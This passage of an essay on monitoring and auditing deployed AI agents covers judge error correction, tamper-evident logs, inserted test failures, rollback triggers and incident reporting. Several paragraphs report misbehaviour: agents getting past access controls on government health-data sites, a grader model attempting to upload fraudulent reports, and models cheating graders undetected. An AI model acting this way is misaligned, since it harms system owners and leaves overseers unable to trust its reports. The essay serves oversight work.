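An operator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If $m$ is the share of conversations flagged, $s$ the share of failures that the judge catches and $f$ the share of acceptable conversations that it wrongly flags, the true failure rate is

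$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

For rare failures, this requires knowing $f$ very precisely. If $f$ is actually 0.50%, an operator who believed it was 0.49% would estimate twice the true rate, and one who believed it was 0.51% would estimate a negative rate.

It is safer to have people label a random sample. GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the documentation for a statistical software library, describes how to combine a few human labels with many automated ones:

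$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate elsewhere} - \text{judge's rate in sample})$$

Since the sample is random, the judge's two rates differ only by chance, and the term in brackets is zero on average. The judge's mistakes therefore can't bias the estimate. The term corrects for a sample that happened to contain unusually many or few conversations that look like failures to the judge. The weight $\lambda$ should be larger the more closely the judge agrees with people.

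For example, people label 1,000 of 100,000 conversations and find 80 failures, or 8%. The judge flagged 11.5% of the same sample and 12% of the other conversations, so the sample probably contained slightly too few failures. With a $\lambda$ of 0.65, the estimate is 8.3%. If the judge caught 75 of the 80 failures, using its flags reduces the typical error from 0.86 to 0.56 percentage points, about as much as labelling 1,300 more conversations.

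GLIDE repeats this for each new batch and raises an alarm when the lower limit of a confidence sequence exceeds the highest failure rate the operator will tolerate. The weight for each batch must come from earlier batches, because choosing it after seeing the current one would invalidate the error guarantee. As with Wald's test, a long good record delays the alarm, unless the operator averages only recent batches.

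A simple random sample works badly for rare failures. In the example with 100 failures in a million conversations, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. The operator should therefore have people label a larger share of the flagged conversations than of the unflagged ones, and weight the results accordingly. If they label 500 of the 5,090 flagged conversations, they should find about nine failures, which implies about 90 in total, give or take 30. The failures that the judge missed are much harder to count. If people label 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures, there could still be up to about 1,000 failures among the rest, by the rule of three.

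Real judges also make non-random errors. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of the responses in that case as incorrect and others as correct. In another case, on October 6, a model serving as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

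The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that graders can make the failures they miss more common. If a model cheats during training and the grader doesn't notice, the model gets a reward and becomes more likely to cheat again. A company that uses the same grader for training and for counting failures could therefore see its count fall while undetected failures increase. An auditor should insist that the company use a different grader for the count and have people check some of the conversations that neither grader flagged.

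### How an audit could work

An audit of a trigger starts before the release, when the operator fixes the rule and its date. The operator can give the rule to the auditor or publish a *cryptographic hash* of it, which is a short string of characters calculated from a file. In practice, nobody can change the file without changing the string. The operator can therefore keep the rule private at first and publish it later, when anyone can check that it matches the string.

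Hashes also protect the logs. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the next one. If the operator sends the auditor the latest hash every day, the operator can't rewrite last week's entries undetected. The number of runs needs the same protection as the number of failures, because in the score for the agent that manages companies' files, 55,000 invented runs cancel one real failure. The auditor can check the number of runs against customers' bills.

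An auditor can use a tamper-evident log to detect later changes, but not to find failures that nobody recorded. The auditor therefore inserts known failures and counts how many the operator finds. For this agent, the auditor could set up fictitious customers and have a script change files outside the assigned task, which harms nobody. If the operator detects 150 of 200 inserted failures, its detection rate is about 75%, with a 95% interval from 69 to 81%. If the operator logged 30 real failures, this rate suggests that about 40 occurred.

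That estimate is probably too low, because auditors insert the failures they can imagine, and these may be easier to detect than real ones. The test also requires that staff cannot recognise the fictitious customers. The auditor should repeat it for each new version of the agent or its monitoring, because if the detection rate falls from 75% to 50%, the true failure rate can rise by half without changing the number of failures logged.

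Next, the auditor replays the rule on the log. The agent's score rises by 1.10 with each failure and falls by 2 per 100,000 runs. A score of 3 triggers a warning, and a score of 5 triggers a rollback. In this example, the new version fails seven times, and the operator later relabels the fifth failure as a customer's mistake.

| Failure | Run at which it occurred | Score with all seven failures | Score without the fifth |
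|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 75,000 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 90,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 130,000 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 145,000 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 160,000 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Relabelling the fifth of the seven failures meant that the operator no longer had to roll back at run 160,000. The relabelling may be correct, since customers make mistakes. But the auditor should read every relabelled case near a threshold and check whether the operator examined the failures it kept as carefully as the one it removed.

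Finally, whenever the operator overrides the rule, it has to record its reasons the same day, with the name of the person responsible. Each reason may sound plausible by itself, but if the auditor later finds a real fault behind seven of ten overridden alarms, the rule was right more often than the people who overrode it. Such a record might have helped at Mid Staffordshire, the hospital organisation that kept blaming alarms about deaths on the way it coded patient records.

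An operator could pass all these checks and still have set the threshold too high, or defined failure so narrowly that the log omits the harm people care about. An auditor can criticise both choices, but has to argue from the harm failures cause and what would be lost by stopping the deployment.

### What clinical trials do

Medicine has long used a similar arrangement. In many large trials, the sponsor, often a drug company, appoints an independent committee of doctors and statisticians to monitor the results. During the trial, the committee sees how patients in each treatment group are doing. The sponsor and the treating doctors usually don't see these comparisons, so early results can't influence how they run the trial. At planned meetings, the committee uses statistical boundaries written in advance to help decide whether to recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

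One such committee monitored the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone therapy after menopause with 16,608 women. In 2002 it recommended ending the trial about three years early. The number of breast cancers had crossed a boundary set beforehand, so the committee did not have to decide after seeing the data how many were too many. An overall index of benefits and harms also pointed to net harm.

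An AI company could copy much of this, including the written rules, the planned meetings and committee members with no stake in the product's success. Hiding the results from the company would be harder, because its engineers have to study failures to fix them. The company could still withhold ongoing comparisons between versions from the staff who classify failures. A committee for an AI system would also often lack a comparison group, because the old version usually has no users after a full release.

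Trial committees generally only advise the sponsor, which makes the decision. That works partly because a sponsor that ignored a warning would have to explain itself to regulators and ethics boards. For an AI system with no comparable oversight, it would be better to let the committee impose a temporary restriction itself, at least for failures that could cause irreversible harm.

### What outsiders get today

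The main new arrangement in the United States is still at an early stage. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

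The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they may start a month before there are standards to audit against. An auditor allowed to read only the company's own summaries could confirm that a procedure exists, but not that the counts are right. The accord will be much more useful if the auditors can see the raw logs, insert failures and publish what they find.

Some companies disclose failures on their own initiative. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases in which its models act against the company's intentions, along with six reports (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). A month later there were 19 reports. They describe what the agents did and sometimes quote the agents' written reasoning, so other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own systems.

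Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 19 published cases. OpenAI found one of them in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but dividing 19 by a billion could make failures look rarer than they are. An outsider doesn't know what share of the failures the review detected, or what share of those OpenAI published. The number of cases may also grow because the company searches harder. According to Forlini, most of the 19 cases date from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

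The best-documented delay concerns an OpenAI agent that broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
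| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and called the form of the notice unacceptable. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Australia's agencies had not noticed the breach either, and OpenAI was not to blame for the nine days its notice took to reach the prime minister's office.

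A stricter reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. A European code for AI providers allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If a five-day limit had applied, the notice would have been due by August 17, more than three weeks before OpenAI sent it. But the limit runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so it would not have shortened whatever part of the first 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed.

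A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can also reward a company for searching slowly. A regulator could counter this by requiring companies to publish how long they took to discover each failure and how long they then took to report it. The European reports also go to authorities, not the public, so researchers and customers can't use them to check a company's claims.

### When a trigger discourages reporting

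Publishing a trigger gives staff a reason to record fewer failures. If the fourth serious failure leads to a rollback, the person who finds it may be tempted to record it as "unclear instructions from the customer" to avoid angering colleagues. The operator may also put off buying a better detector, because it would find more failures and lead to a rollback sooner.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold someone accountable. The two aims call for opposite designs, because people report less to an agency that can fine them.

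The Federal Aviation Administration regulates American airlines, but it handed its voluntary reporting system over to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability, and Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They also point out that regulators may prefer not to invite reports that could make them look bad, which is another reason for a separate body to collect the reports.

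A confidential reporting scheme for AI could let employees and users report faults to a body with no power to punish. That body would send engineers a description of the fault without the reporter's name, and they would search the logs for it. Only failures confirmed in the logs would count towards the trigger. Confidential reports would still lead to action, but no rollback would depend on one employee's willingness to speak up.

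Basing the trigger on estimated failures instead of logged ones would more directly address the disincentive to improve detection. Suppose two companies' agents have had the same amount of use, and an auditor has inserted failures to test what share each company detects.

| | Failures logged | Inserted failures detected | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 30 | 75% | 40 |
| Company B | 15 | 25% | 60 |

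Company B logged half as many failures as Company A, but its agent probably failed more often. A trigger based on logged failures would penalize Company A for monitoring its agent well, while a trigger based on estimated failures would not. The estimates are noisy when counts are small. Company B could also train its detector on the kinds of failure that auditors usually insert, so the auditors would have to keep changing them.

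Penalties should also be much heavier for hiding a failure than for having one. An operator that restricts its system because of its own honest count already loses business. If it also faces the same fine as a company that deleted entries, it has little reason to be honest.

Outsiders can abuse a published trigger too. If 50 complaints in a week force a rollback, a competitor or a group of angry users can file 50 complaints. Checking complaints against the logs before counting them prevents most of this, although it takes time. The operator can also keep the threshold private and publish only its hash. The public then can't tell in advance when a rollback is due, but an auditor who has the threshold can. Once the operator reveals the threshold, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that it wasn't changed.
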